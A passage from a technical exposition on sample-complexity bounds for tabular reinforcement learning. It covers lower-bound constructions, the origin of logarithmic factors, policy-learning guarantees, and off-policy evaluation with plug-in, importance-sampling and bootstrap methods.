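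For policy learning, they obtain a shortfall of order 1/√(K·d_m) + S/(K·d_m). They suspect that the S in the second term comes only from their proof technique.

### Transition probabilities that change over time

In a footnote, Ren and colleagues point out that finding a good policy takes H times as many episodes if the transition probabilities can differ from step to step. Evaluating a fixed policy takes no more episodes than before, apart from logarithms and terms that matter only for small samples. So the increase can't be due only to having H tables to estimate instead of one, each with 1/H of the data, since that also applies to evaluation.

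To see why, suppose that the total reward is at most 1 and that every pair receives a share d of the data at every step. The total variance along a path is then at most of order 1. If this variance is spread evenly over H steps, each step has a standard deviation of about 1/√H.

- **Same probabilities at every step, fixed policy.** Each pair has K·H·d samples, so a one-step error is about (1/√H)/√(K·H·d). In the worst case the process repeats the same error H times, which gives 1/√(K·d).
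- **Changing probabilities, fixed policy.** Each pair has only K·d samples per step, so a one-step error is about (1/√H)/√(K·d), which is √H times as large. But the errors of different steps are now independent. They partly cancel and add up to only √H times a single error, which again gives 1/√(K·d).
- **Changing probabilities, policy chosen from the data.** The learner prefers actions whose estimated values are too high. In the worst case the errors at all H steps therefore point in the same direction, and their sum is √(H/(K·d)).

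The number of episodes needed for error ε is 1/(d·ε²) in the first two cases and H/(d·ε²) in the third. If each reward can be as large as 1, all three numbers are H² times larger. For changing probabilities, this gives the H² for one fixed policy and the H³ for near-optimal policies in Yin, Bai and Wang's results from the previous section.

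## Lower bounds and the logarithmic factors

With n samples from each state, the worst-case error of the plug-in estimator is at most of order √(log(S/δ)/((1−γ)³n)). Determining whether a better estimator could achieve the same error with less data requires a lower bound, which holds for every possible estimator.

### Two models that the data cannot tell apart

The usual proof starts with two models whose values differ by more than 2ε. If an estimator had error at most ε in both models, we could tell which one produced the data by picking the model whose value is closer to the estimate. So if there is too little data to tell the models apart, no estimator can be accurate in both.

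The machine from the earlier sections provides such a pair. Let the first machine survive each step with probability p = (4γ−1)/(3γ), as in the previous section, and the second with probability p + α. For γ near 1, a rough count takes three lines:

1. A working machine is worth 0.75/(1−γ), so raising p by α raises its value by about 0.56α/(1−γ)². A gap of 2ε therefore requires an α of about 3.6(1−γ)²ε.
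2. The only useful information in the data is the number of breakdowns in n steps. Its mean changes by nα, and its standard deviation is about √(n(1−γ)/3).
3. The change is smaller than one standard deviation unless n is at least (1−γ)/(3α²), which is about 0.026/((1−γ)³ε²).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the two machines have values of 75 and 77.1. In 3,000 recorded steps, the first breaks down 10.1 times on average and the second 9.0 times, each with a standard deviation of about 3, so the number of breakdowns does not reliably show which machine produced the data.

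Chen and colleagues turn this into a proof with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two survival probabilities p and q, it is

KL(p‖q) = p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q)).

The divergence adds up over independent samples, and it is at most (p−q)²/(q(1−q)). After n samples, the divergence between the two models is therefore at most β = 2nα²/(1−p). With α = 32(1−γ)²ε/(9γ²), which makes the gap in value exceed 2ε, β is at most 256(1−γ)³ε²n. A standard inequality then implies that any rule for identifying the model fails, in at least one of the two, with probability at least

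max{ exp(−β)/4, (1 − √(β/2))/2 }.

For β ≤ 0.9 this is at least 0.1. So if n is at most 0.003/((1−γ)³ε²), every estimator has an error above ε with probability at least 0.1 in at least one of the models. The result holds for γ ≥ 2/3 and ε below 1/(32(1−γ)). The horizon factor of the plug-in estimator is therefore unavoidable.

The exponential in the inequality also explains the factor log(1/δ). To push the failure probability down to δ in both models, we need exp(−β)/4 ≤ δ, and hence

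n ≥ log(1/(4δ)) / (256(1−γ)³ε²).

### Why the largest of S errors costs a logarithm

Pananjady and Wainwright place S/2 copies of the two-state chain side by side to show how the error depends on S, since a single copy has only two states.

The plug-in estimator does worse with more copies because each copy has its own independent sampling error, and the sup norm measures the largest. If n is large enough for the errors to be roughly normal, the largest of 50 errors stays below 3.3 standard deviations 95 percent of the time. For 5,000 copies, the corresponding limit is 4.4 standard deviations. This limit grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of copies.

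Showing that every estimator has this problem takes a different argument. Suppose all copies have the same survival probability p, except for one unknown copy whose probability is slightly lower. With only two candidates, we could find it once its shortfall exceeded a few standard deviations. But among thousands of ordinary copies, some will fall that far short by chance, so the altered copy is hard to distinguish from them.

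Pananjady and Wainwright lower the survival probability of the altered copy by

(1/8)·√( p(1−p)·log(S/2) / n ).

This is √(log(S/2))/8 standard deviations of the observed frequency. The proof then uses Fano's inequality from information theory. If m answers are equally likely and the data carry information I about the right one, any guess is wrong with probability at least 1 − (I + log 2)/log m. Here m is S/2 and I is at most log(S/2)/32, so the data supply at most 1/32 of the information needed to identify the copy. With 100 states, any guess is wrong at least 79 percent of the time.

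Moving the alteration from one copy to another changes the value function by an amount of order √(log(S/2)/((1−γ)³n)) in the sup norm. An estimator whose error was always below half that amount would reveal which copy was altered, so no such estimator exists.

The copies are necessary only because the error is measured in the sup norm. Pananjady and Wainwright point out in a footnote that a single two-state chain is enough for a lower bound on the error at one fixed state. The first-order variance of V̂(s) at a single state also doesn't contain log S. So someone who only wants the value of one starting state has no reason to expect the error to grow with log S when n is large.

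### The lower bound for policy evaluation

Theorem 2 of Pananjady and Wainwright combines this construction with one for noisy rewards. Let R be the largest absolute mean reward and ρ the noise level of the observed rewards. Suppose that γ ≥ 1/2, that n is at least a constant times log(S/2)/(1−γ), and that R is at least ρ√(log(S)/n). Then for every estimator there is a process on which its expected sup-norm error is at least

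c/(1−γ) × √(log(S/2)/n) × ( R/√(1−γ) + ρ ),

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem.

The noise term comes from an even simpler family of processes, in which every state always leads back to itself and one unknown state has a slightly higher reward than the others. An error in that state's estimated reward recurs at every step, which multiplies the error by 1/(1−γ). Fano's inequality again gives the log S factor, because the higher-reward state could be any of the S states.

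The next table sets the theorem beside their upper bound for the plug-in estimator, omitting constants.

| | Upper bound, plug-in estimator | Lower bound, every estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Error from unknown transitions | R·√(log(8S/δ)/((1−γ)³n)) | R·√(log(S/2)/((1−γ)³n)) |
| Error from noisy rewards | ρ·√(log(8S/δ)/n)/(1−γ) | ρ·√(log(S/2)/n)/(1−γ) |
| Smallest n covered | log(8S/δ)/(1−γ)² | log(S/2)/(1−γ) |

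Both error terms match except for δ, which can't appear on the right because the theorem bounds an expected error. The two-model argument fills this gap for known rewards. It requires n to be of order log(1/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²), and the argument with many copies requires log S in place of log(1/δ). Since log(S/δ) is the sum of these logarithms, it is at most twice the larger one. The sample size for evaluating one fixed policy in the sup norm is therefore of order

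log(S/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

per state, and no further logarithm belongs in it.

The last row of the table matters less than it seems to. When n is of order log(S/2)/(1−γ), the lower bound on the error is already of order R/(1−γ), the full scale of the values. The proof in the previous section also shows that, with known rewards, the upper bound holds for every n.

Another part of Theorem 2 concerns processes where the standard deviation σ(s) of the next state's value is at most v in every state. If the span of V can be as large as v/√(1−γ), every estimator has an expected error of at least order (v + ρ)·√(log(S/2)/n)/(1−γ) on some such process. The plug-in estimator's upper bound for this class has an extra term proportional to the span divided by n, and the jackpot example in an earlier section shows that the estimator can make errors of this kind. Median-of-means has no such term and matches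 the lower bound. So the plug-in estimator is optimal, up to constants, over all processes with bounded rewards, but median-of-means is the better choice if all we know is that σ(s) is small.

### Where each logarithm comes from

Published bounds contain up to six different logarithms. The table lists where each one arises and whether it is necessary. For policy learning, "necessary" means necessary for methods that fix the number of samples from each state-action pair in advance.

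| Logarithm | Origin | Evaluating a fixed policy | Learning a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(1/δ) | Tail of the sampling error | Necessary | Necessary |
| log S | Largest of S errors | Necessary in the sup norm | Necessary |
| log A | Choice among A actions in each state | Absent | Necessary |
| log K | K policies evaluated at once | Absent for K = 1 | Does not apply |
| log(1/(1−γ)) | Auxiliary functions in proofs | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
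| log n or log(1/ε) | Grids in proofs | Absent | Unnecessary |

The logarithm of the number of policies comes from the union bound, and whether it is necessary depends on the policies. If K policies choose different actions in every state, they share no data, and evaluating them all is like evaluating one policy on K·S states. By the argument with many copies, log(S·K) is then unavoidable. If the policies differ in only a few states, most of their errors are the same, and the union bound is loose. For the class of all deterministic policies, the logarithm becomes the factor of S discussed earlier.

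The horizon appears inside the logarithm in Chen and colleagues' evaluation bound because their proof is recursive and has several levels. At γ = 0.99 there are six levels, which add only log 6, or 1.8, to the logarithm. Their theorem states the simpler log(S/(δ(1−γ))), in which the horizon adds log 100, or 4.6. The complete proof in the previous section adds no horizon term to the logarithm.

### Logarithms in policy learning

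When we learn a policy from the data, the proof has to bound (P̂ − P)V̂*, where V̂* is the optimal value function in the estimated model. V̂* depends on the same samples as P̂, so Bernstein's inequality doesn't apply directly.

In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues introduced a way around this, which later work adopted. To study the samples from one state s, they modify the estimated model so that the process stays in s forever once it gets there, and set the rewards there so that s has some value u. The modified model does not use the samples from s, so its optimal value function is independent of them. If u equals V̂*(s), this function is V̂*.

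We don't know V̂*(s) in advance, and it depends on the samples from s. The proof therefore applies Bernstein's inequality to every u on a fine grid and takes a union bound over the grid. In Chen and colleagues' version, the grid has n + 1 points, which puts n inside the logarithm. With 100 states, two actions, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and a million samples per pair, their logarithm is log(16SAn/((1−γ)δ)) = 29.5. Without n and the horizon, it would be 11.1, and the error bound would be 39 percent smaller.

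Zurek and Chen replaced the grid with two points. Let V_u be the best value function of the modified model. Take the case where the best policy in the estimated model uses action a in state s, and define

φ(u) = (u − r(s,a))/γ − (average of V_u over the next state under P).

This measures how far u is from satisfying the Bellman equation at s. Let φ̂ be the same function with P̂ in place of P. The argument has three steps:

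1. At u = V̂*(s), φ̂ is zero, because V̂* solves the Bellman equation of the estimated model. Hence φ(u) equals φ(u) − φ̂(u), which is the one-step error (P̂ − P)V̂* that we want to bound.
2. Both functions are strictly increasing. Raising u by 1 raises V_u by at most 1 in any state, so the average grows more slowly than u/γ.
3. Choose one point where φ̂ is very likely negative and another where it is very likely positive, without using the samples from s. Then V̂*(s) lies between them, and the one-step error lies between the values of φ at the two points.

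Bernstein's inequality is needed only at these two points, no matter how large n and the horizon are. Choosing the points close enough together to get a sharp bound takes more work.

The resulting guarantee for learning is that a total of order

S·A·log(S·A/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples is enough to find a policy within ε of the best, for every ε up to 1/(1−γ). Earlier results either had extra logarithms or covered a smaller range of ε. For S = 100 and γ = 0.99, where values go up to 100, Azar, Munos and Kappen's 2013 bound has the right logarithm but applies only to ε up to 1. The 2020 bound by Agarwal and colleagues reaches 10, with a horizon factor in the logarithm.

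Removing the horizon logarithm also improves results for undiscounted problems, where the aim is to maximise the long-run average reward. A common method solves a discounted problem whose horizon grows at least as fast as √n. A factor of log(1/(1−γ)) in the error bound then becomes a factor of log n, so the bound falls more slowly than 1/√n. Zurek and Chen's bound does not have this factor and falls as 1/√n.

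They also proved a matching lower bound. In their family of processes, S − 1 states each pay 1 per step until the process falls into a state that pays nothing forever. In each paying state, action 1 keeps the process there with probability γ + (1−γ)²ε/2, and the other actions with probability γ. A single state-action pair, hidden among (S−1)(A−1) candidates, does so with probability γ + (1−γ)²ε. A nearly optimal policy must usually choose action 1 everywhere except in the state with the hidden pair, so the policy gives away where that pair is. Finding it requires at least

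S·A·log(S·A/(8δ)) / (96(1−γ)³ε²)

samples in total if the learned policy is to be within ε/27 of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem requires A ≥ 3, γ ≥ 1/2, δ ≤ 1/4 and ε at most 1/(2(1−γ)).

This bound covers only nonadaptive sampling, where the number of samples from each pair is fixed before any data are collected. An adaptive learner could stop sampling pairs that look ordinary and concentrate on the doubtful ones. For adaptive learners, the best lower bound that Zurek and Chen list, proved by Feng and colleagues in 2020, has the same horizon factor but a logarithmic factor of only log(1/δ). Whether the log(S·A) term is necessary for adaptive learners remains open.

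None of this implies that log S is necessary for evaluation. Zurek and Chen's family has (S−1)(A−1) hidden pairs, so it has none when A = 1. Chen and colleagues' lower bound for learning, which contains log(S·A), uses 1 + (S−1)(A−1) models, so only one model remains when A = 1. For evaluation, the argument for the logarithm depends on Pananjady and Wainwright's copies, which differ in their transitions rather than in their best actions.

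### A gap in the 2013 lower bound

In 2013, Azar, Munos and Kappen stated a lower bound with a log(S·A/δ) factor for estimating the optimal Q-function with adaptive sampling. In an appendix, Zurek and Chen identify two steps in its proof that don't hold in general.

The first step considers only estimators whose estimate for a pair (s,a) uses only certain samples from that pair. This restriction can exclude better estimators, because in the processes used for the proof, different pairs share a parameter that determines the Q-function, so samples from one pair help with estimating another.

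The second step treats the estimation failures at different pairs as independent once we know how many samples each pair received. Adaptive sampling can break this independence. For example, if a learner takes extra samples from a second pair only when the first pair's samples look unusual, the number of samples from the second pair gives information about the outcome at the first.

Independence between the estimates produces the log(S·A) factor. If each of S·A estimates fails independently with probability q, the probability that at least one fails is about S·A·q when this product is small. Keeping it below δ requires q ≤ δ/(S·A), and since q falls exponentially with n, the required n contains log(S·A/δ). If the failures could all happen together, q ≤ δ might be enough, leaving only log(1/δ).

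The two-model argument separately establishes the horizon factor of the 2013 bound, so that factor is not in doubt. Pananjady and Wainwright's lower bound is also unaffected because, although they borrowed the general construction from Azar and colleagues, their proof uses Fano's inequality and a fixed number of samples per state.

### How large the logarithms and constants are

With δ = 0.05, increasing the number of states from 100 to 10,000 raises log(4S/δ) from 9.0 to 13.6. This raises the error bound for a fixed policy by 23 percent, and we would need 51 percent more samples per state to keep the bound unchanged. An unnecessary factor of 1/(1−γ) inside the logarithm has the same effect at γ = 0.99, because it also multiplies the argument by 100.

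The constants matter far more than the logarithmic factors. Suppose we want to evaluate the two-state machine at γ = 0.99 and be 90 percent confident that the error is at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The table compares four calculations of the number of samples needed per state.

| Calculation | Samples per state |
|---|---|
| Lower bound of Chen and colleagues | 3,000 |
| Normal approximation for the plug-in estimator on this machine | 280,000 |
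| Upper bound from the previous section, with constant 7 | 215 million |
| Upper bound of Zurek and Chen with A = 1 | 7.9 billion |

All four grow as 1/((1−γ)³ε²), and theorists would describe the bounds as matching up to constants, but an analyst who used the last one to plan a study would collect about 28,000 times as much data as the machine requires. For policy learning, the constants in Zurek and Chen's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of almost 100 million in the sample size.

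The constants are this loose because each step of a proof has to cover the worst case, and different steps have different worst cases. Researchers also have little reason to improve them. Zurek and Chen write that they did not try to optimise the constant of 802 in their average-reward bound.

A pilot sample is a better basis for planning. We can use it to estimate the standard deviation of V̂, either with the variance formula of Mannor and colleagues or by resampling. Since the error falls as 1/√n, we can then calculate the sample size needed for the target error. This works only if the pilot contains enough of the events that matter. For example, if the machine never breaks down in the pilot, the estimated standard deviation is zero.

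## Logged data instead of a simulator

The results so far assume a simulator that returns n independent next states for every state-action pair. With logged data, the behaviour policy determines how often each pair occurs, so some pairs may have thousands of samples and others none. The transitions within a trajectory also depend on each other.

### Counting by the rarest pair

The simplest way to reuse the earlier bounds is to pretend that every pair has only as many samples as the rarest one. Let d_m be the smallest share of the N logged transitions that we expect any pair to receive. The rarest pair then has N·d_m samples on average, and putting this number in place of n turns the central rate into

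√( log(S/δ) / ((1−γ)³ · N · d_m) ).

The actual counts fluctuate, but relatively little once they are moderately large. If the transitions are independent, a pair with an expected count of m has fewer than m/2 samples with probability at most exp(−m/8). If there are 200 pairs and the rarest has an expected count of 67, all 200 have at least half their expected counts with probability at least 95 percent.

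The shares of the S·A pairs add up to 1, so the smallest share, d_m, is at most 1/(S·A). Uniform visits reach this maximum, and the rate becomes √(S·A·log(S/δ)/((1−γ)³N)), the same as for a simulator that spreads N samples evenly. Uneven visits give a larger bound. With a million transitions, 100 states and two actions, uniform visits give every pair 5,000 samples. If the rarest pair instead makes up 1 in 10,000 transitions, it gets only 100 samples, and the bound is about seven times as large.

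When the data consist of K episodes and the transition probabilities change from step to step, K·d_m replaces n, as in the uniform-convergence rates quoted earlier. Here d_m is the smallest probability of visiting any state-action pair at any step.

The conversion is safe but often pessimistic, because the evaluated policy may hardly use the rarest pair.

### A variance formula for one starting distribution

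We can get a sharper answer if we fix a known distribution of starting states and estimate only the average value under it. Suppose the data contain K episodes of H steps, rewards are not discounted, and the transition probabilities can change from step to step. Let w_t(s,a) be the probability that the evaluated policy visits the pair (s,a) at step t, and b_t(s,a) the same probability for the behaviour policy. Let σ_t²(s,a) be the variance of the next state's value, plus the variance of the reward if it is random.

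The first-order error is a sum of one-step errors weighted by how often the evaluated policy visits each state-action pair, and the variances of the terms add, as in the simulator formula. With logged data, however, each pair has its own sample size. About K·b_t(s,a) episodes contain the pair (s,a) at step t, so its one-step error has variance σ_t²(s,a)/(K·b_t(s,a)).

The result is

variance ≈ (1/K) × sum over t, s and a of w_t(s,a)² σ_t²(s,a) / b_t(s,a).

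Papers usually write this as the average of (w_t/b_t)²σ_t² over the behaviour policy's visits. The two forms are equal because b·(w/b)² = w²/b.

Yin and Wang proved in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* that the mean squared error of the plug-in estimator is at most this expression, apart from terms that shrink faster than 1/K. The main difficulty is that a state-action pair may by chance have far fewer samples than expected, so they analyzed a hypothetical estimator that uses the true transition probabilities for such pairs. It can't be computed in practice because those probabilities are unknown, but it is unbiased and, with high probability, equals the plug-in estimator.

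### Two actions with even and uneven logging

Suppose we have 1,000 episodes that all start in the same state, which has two actions. After either action, the next state is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, so σ = 5 for both state-action pairs. Nothing else is random. The formula gives a variance of 25/1,000 times the mismatch factor w₁²/b₁ + w₂²/b₂. The table lists this factor, with the standard deviation of the estimated value in brackets.

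| Evaluated policy's shares | Logged 50/50 | Logged 95/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 (0.16) | 5.26 (0.36) |
| 95/5 | 1.81 (0.21) | 1.00 (0.16) |
| 5/95 | 1.81 (0.21) | 18.05 (0.67) |
| Any policy, by the rarest pair | 2.00 (0.22) | 20.00 (0.71) |

With a 95/5 log, the conversion by the rarest state-action pair gives nearly the right variance for the 5/95 policy, which usually takes the rarely logged action. For the policy that matches the log, it overstates the variance by a factor of 20. Evaluating the 5/95 policy to the same accuracy takes ten times as many episodes with the 95/5 log as with the even one.

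A rare pair also adds no error if its outcome is certain. If the second action always led to the same state, its σ would be zero and only w₁²/b₁ would remain. For the 50/50 policy, the factor would then be 0.50 with the even log and 0.26 with the uneven one, because the uneven log has more samples of the action whose outcome is uncertain.

Duan and Wang write the mismatch factor as 1 + χ², where χ² is Pearson's divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For a table, their bound on the error is of order H²·√((1 + χ²)/N), where N is the number of transitions. The comparison is between visits combined over all steps, and the bound replaces each one-step variance with its largest possible value, so it doesn't include the saving from the total-variance argument.

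### How the number of states drops out and returns

The variance formula contains no explicit S. Suppose the evaluated policy never visits a pair more than C times as often as the behaviour policy does at the same step, so that w_t/b_t ≤ C. Then w_t²/b_t is at most C·w_t, and the variance is at most C/K times the sum of the one-step variances along the evaluated policy's path. For rewards in [0,1], that sum is at most H²/4, so the standard deviation is at most

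(H/2)·√(C/K).

This holds for 10 states or 10 million, as long as K is large enough for the first-order approximation. (Ren and colleagues' rate has the same form, with 1/d_m in place of C.)

The error can still depend on the number of states through the mismatch factor C. Suppose the behaviour policy visits all state-action pairs equally often, so that b_t = 1/(S·A). If the evaluated policy is deterministic and visits all states equally often, w_t is 1/S at the pairs it uses, and the ratio w_t/b_t there is A. If it visits only one state, the ratio there is S·A. With 100 states and two actions, the mismatch factor is 2 in the first case and 200 in the second, so the standard deviation can differ by a factor of ten.

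S also affects how much data the formula needs before it is accurate. Yin and Wang's theorem requires, among other conditions, that K exceed 16·log(K) divided by the smallest visit probability. If visits are spread evenly over 200 state-action pairs, K must be at least about 33,000 episodes.

Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived the discounted counterpart for transition probabilities that stay the same over time. Let w(s,a) be the evaluated policy's expected discounted number of visits, and b(s,a) the pair's share of N independently logged transitions. With known rewards, and on this reference's scale for values, the variance is

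(γ²/N) × sum over s and a of w(s,a)² σ²(s,a) / b(s,a).

The visits w add up to 1/(1−γ), so (1−γ)w(s,a) is the share of the policy's visits that go to (s,a). If this share is at most C times b(s,a) for every pair (s,a), the total-variance bound from the section on the horizon limits the variance to 2C/((1−γ)³N). The standard deviation therefore follows the central rate with N/C in place of n. The log S is absent because we are estimating a single number.

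### Why no estimator does better in large samples

The Cramér–Rao bound is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated it for recorded episodes with a reward only at the end. Changing the transition probability P(s′|s,a) at step t changes the policy's value at the rate w_t(s,a)·V(s′). The only data about the row of P for (s,a) at that step are the next states recorded after visits to the pair, which number K·b_t(s,a) on average. Combining these two facts gives exactly the variance formula above. Yin and Wang note that extending the result to rewards at every step is straightforward.

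The classical bound does not strictly apply to the plug-in estimator, which is slightly biased, but modern asymptotic theory provides a version that does. An estimator can have an error below the bound at one particular process, but it then does worse at nearby processes. For example, an estimator that ignores the data and always returns 5 has no error when the value is 5. In this local sense, the plug-in estimator has the smallest possible large-sample error for every individual process, which is a stronger property than being optimal in the worst case.

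Even when the behaviour policy and the evaluated policy are the same, the plug-in estimator can be more accurate than averaging the recorded returns. The average return varies partly because the actions are sampled, and the plug-in estimator removes this part of the variance by averaging over the policy's known action probabilities. In a two-state simulation by Wang and colleagues with 1,000 episodes, the 95 percent confidence intervals had an average width of 0.33 for the average return and 0.25 for the plug-in estimate, so averaging returns would need about 1.8 times as many episodes to reach the same width.

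### Pairs missing from the data

When b_t(s,a) is zero and w_t(s,a) is not, the variance formula divides by zero, and the data cannot determine the value of the policy being evaluated. In the example with two actions, suppose the behaviour policy never takes the second one. If that action always leads to a state worth 10 in one process and to a state worth 0 in another, logs from the two processes have the same distribution. But a policy that takes each action half the time has a value of 7.5 in the first process and 2.5 in the second. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 2.5 in one of them, however many episodes the log contains.

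An implementation still has to fill the empty row. Yin and Wang set the missing transition probabilities and rewards to zero, so the pair contributes nothing to the value. *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Karabag and Topcu, 2023) instead makes a state without recorded transitions lead back to itself until the episode ends. Both rules are guesses, and more data from the same behaviour policy doesn't improve them.

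The resulting error depends on how often the evaluated policy uses the missing pair. If it does so in 1 percent of episodes, and the value afterwards could be anything from 0 to 100, the unavoidable error is 0.5. If it never does so, the missing pair causes no error. Guarantees therefore usually assume that the behaviour policy visits every pair that the evaluated policy visits. Even occasional random actions help, because the error for a rarely visited pair eventually shrinks as data accumulates.

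### Dependent transitions

If the transition probabilities change from step to step, each episode supplies at most one sample of a given state-action pair at a given step. The samples used to estimate the same row of P̂ therefore come from different episodes and are independent. Dependence matters when the probabilities stay the same and we pool visits from all steps.

Pooling can bias P̂ itself. Karabag and Topcu show this with a chain that works like the machine from the earlier sections. In their example, each recording ends when the machine breaks. A machine that breaks at the first step gives an estimated survival probability of 0, and one that breaks at the twentieth gives 0.95. If the true probability is 0.9, these single-run estimates average 0.74. The bias is largest, about 0.22, when the true survival probability is near 0.7.

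The bias arises because the number of samples depends on their outcomes. It shrinks quickly when we pool several runs before dividing. With 100 runs and a true probability of 0.9, the bias is about 0.0009, a tenth of the standard deviation of the estimate.

More generally, the deviations of the next state's value from its mean are uncorrelated and average to zero even though the transitions are dependent, like the surprises in the total-variance argument. Sums of such deviations are martingales, and Freedman proved a version of Bernstein's inequality for them. Duan and Wang use it to bound the leading term of the error for whole episodes.

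The greater danger of a single long trajectory is poor coverage, because it may never leave one part of the state space. Kallus and Uehara show that one trajectory can be enough if the process mixes, meaning that its state depends less and less on where it started, and if the behaviour policy's long-run visits cover those of the evaluated policy. The mean squared error then falls as one over the total number of transitions. If the transition probabilities change over time, the error falls only as one over the number of trajectories, because later steps contain no information about earlier probabilities.

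Karabag and Topcu proved a discounted bound for dependent data without assuming that the process mixes. In their setting every path ends with probability 1−γ at each step, which is equivalent to discounting. Let x_π(s,a) and x_b(s,a) be the expected numbers of visits per path under the evaluated policy and the behaviour policy. Up to logarithms, an error of at most ε requires no more paths than the smaller of these two numbers:

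- the largest value over all pairs of S / ((1−γ)⁴ · x_b(s,a) · ε²)
- the largest value of S³A² · x_π(s,a)² / ((1−γ)² · x_b(s,a) · ε²) over the pairs that the evaluated policy visits more than negligibly often

The first condition requires good coverage of every state-action pair. The second requires it only for pairs the evaluated policy visits, but involves higher powers of S and A. The full theorem interpolates between the two conditions. In both cases, the data must also contain enough paths for each relevant pair to appear at least once.

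With uniform visits, the first condition requires S²·A/((1−γ)⁴ε²) transitions in total. This is S/(1−γ) times the order needed with independent samples for one fixed policy, or 10,000 times for S = 100 and γ = 0.99. The gap arises mainly because the proof relies on estimating whole rows of P and on a crude horizon argument, rather than because the data are dependent. The same rate appeared earlier for independent data when the guarantee had to cover all policies.

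### Importance sampling

Importance sampling avoids estimating a model by multiplying the return of each logged episode by a weight and averaging the results. The weight is the probability of the episode's actions under the evaluated policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. The estimate is unbiased if the behaviour policy is known and takes every action that the evaluated policy might take. It remains unbiased when the recorded states omit something relevant, so that the next state depends on earlier history. In that case, the plug-in estimator can be wrong even with unlimited data.

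The drawback is that the weight is a product with one factor per step. Suppose that in every state the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 50/50, and the evaluated policy with probabilities 75/25. Each factor is then 1.5 or 0.5, and its mean square is 1.25. The mean square of the whole weight is 9.3 after 10 steps and about 5 billion after 100. A few episodes with huge weights then dominate the average. If both policies visit the states equally often, the mismatch factor for the plug-in estimator stays at 1.25 however long the episode is.

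Jiang and Li also calculated the Cramér–Rao bound for the case where each state is the entire history, so that different histories never lead to the same state. The squared ratio of visits then becomes the squared product of action ratios, which makes exponential growth unavoidable for every unbiased estimator in such problems. The plug-in estimator avoids this growth only because it can combine episodes that reached the same state by different routes, which is valid only if the process is Markov. Jiang and Li consider such assumptions a drawback, since each one makes an evaluation less credible.

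As a compromise, their "doubly robust" estimator subtracts a model's predictions from the weighted returns and adds them back in a way that keeps the estimate unbiased even if the model is wrong. With a perfect Q-function, its variance equals the bound for histories, but still contains the product of action ratios.

Marginalised importance sampling reduces the error's growth with the horizon H from exponential to polynomial. It estimates how often the evaluated policy would visit each state, instead of weighting whole histories. The 2019 version by Xie and colleagues reached a mean squared error of order H³/K, where K is the number of episodes. Yin and Wang reduced this to H²/K by replacing the remaining action weights with separate counts for each state-action pair. In the tabular setting, their method is the same as the plug-in estimator.

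The extra factor of H comes from the action weights. They multiply values as large as H, so the random choice of action adds a variance of order H² at every step, even when the transitions are deterministic, and a total of order H³ over H steps. The plug-in estimator has only the one-step variances of the next state's value, which sum to at most H²/4 along a path.

Yin and Wang tested this difference on a two-state process, using 1,024 episodes and varying the horizon H. As H increased, the relative error levelled off for the new estimator and grew roughly as √H for the older one, consistent with the two rates.

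For discounted problems, Karabag and Topcu compare their model-based bound with one for ordinary importance sampling. The importance sampling bound guarantees accuracy with about r^(c/(1−γ)) paths, where r is the largest ratio of action probabilities and c is a constant. With r = 1.5, γ = 0.99 and c = 1, that is about 4 × 10^17 paths. Both results are upper bounds, so they alone don't prove that importance sampling needs more data. The 75/25 example shows that the number of paths needed does grow exponentially for some processes, though not for all.

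### Measuring the error with a model-based bootstrap

Worst-case bounds are of little use for judging a particular estimate. Duan and Wang derived a confidence bound that an analyst can compute from the data. It assumes only that the transitions were recorded in time order, and it holds even if the behaviour policy changed in response to earlier results. But the bound can be very loose. In one example, a process has four state-action pairs and rewards in [0,1], and the data are 1,000 episodes of ten steps whose logged visits match the evaluated policy perfectly. With the bound's tuning parameter set to 1, the 95 percent bound on the error is about 76, although no value can exceed 11.

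Wang and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of the error by simulation. The idea is to treat the estimated model as the truth and see how far off the estimator would be there:

1. Estimate the model from the log and compute the plug-in value of the evaluated policy.
2. Use the estimated model to simulate a new log of the same size under the behaviour policy. If that policy is unknown, estimate it from the observed action frequencies.
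3. Compute the plug-in value from the simulated log and subtract the original plug-in value.
4. Repeat many times. The differences approximate the distribution of the real error.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from the original estimate minus the 97.5th percentile of the differences to the original estimate minus the 2.5th percentile. Wang and colleagues proved that the proportion of data sets for which this interval contains the true value approaches 95 percent as the number of episodes grows, provided that the behaviour policy visits every pair the evaluated policy visits. Unlike resampling whole episodes, the method can also use fragments of trajectories.

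They tested it in two environments. One is a two-state process with ten steps and changing transition probabilities. The behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the evaluated policy takes one of them three quarters of the time in one of the states. The other is cliff-walking, a grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The penalty is 50 for a fall and 1 for any other move, and the moves are partly random. The evaluated policy is nearly optimal, and the behaviour policy sometimes deviates from the greedy action.

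The table gives the coverage and average width of nominal 95 percent intervals over 100 simulated data sets.

| Environment | Episodes | Resampling episodes | Resampling transitions | Model-based bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | 50 | 0.91 / 2.98 | 0.93 / 3.29 | 0.89 / 2.13 |
| Two-state | 100 | 0.92 / 1.53 | 0.93 / 1.77 | 0.93 / 1.36 |
| Two-state | 1,000 | 0.95 / 0.39 | 0.94 / 0.39 | 0.95 / 0.39 |
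| Cliff-walking | 50 | 0.93 / 944 | 0.99 / 2,370 | 0.72 / 687 |
| Cliff-walking | 100 | 0.99 / 66.5 | 1.00 / 264 | 0.86 / 95.9 |
| Cliff-walking | 200 | 0.94 / 5.56 | 0.90 / 5.54 | 0.88 / 5.57 |
| Cliff-walking | 500 | 0.93 / 3.52 | 0.95 / 3.49 | 0.95 / 3.50 |

With 1,000 episodes of the two-state process, the interval extends about 0.2 to either side of the estimate. Its average width was 0.39, compared with 0.25 when the data came from the evaluated policy, so reaching the same precision with data from a different policy takes about 2.6 times as many episodes.

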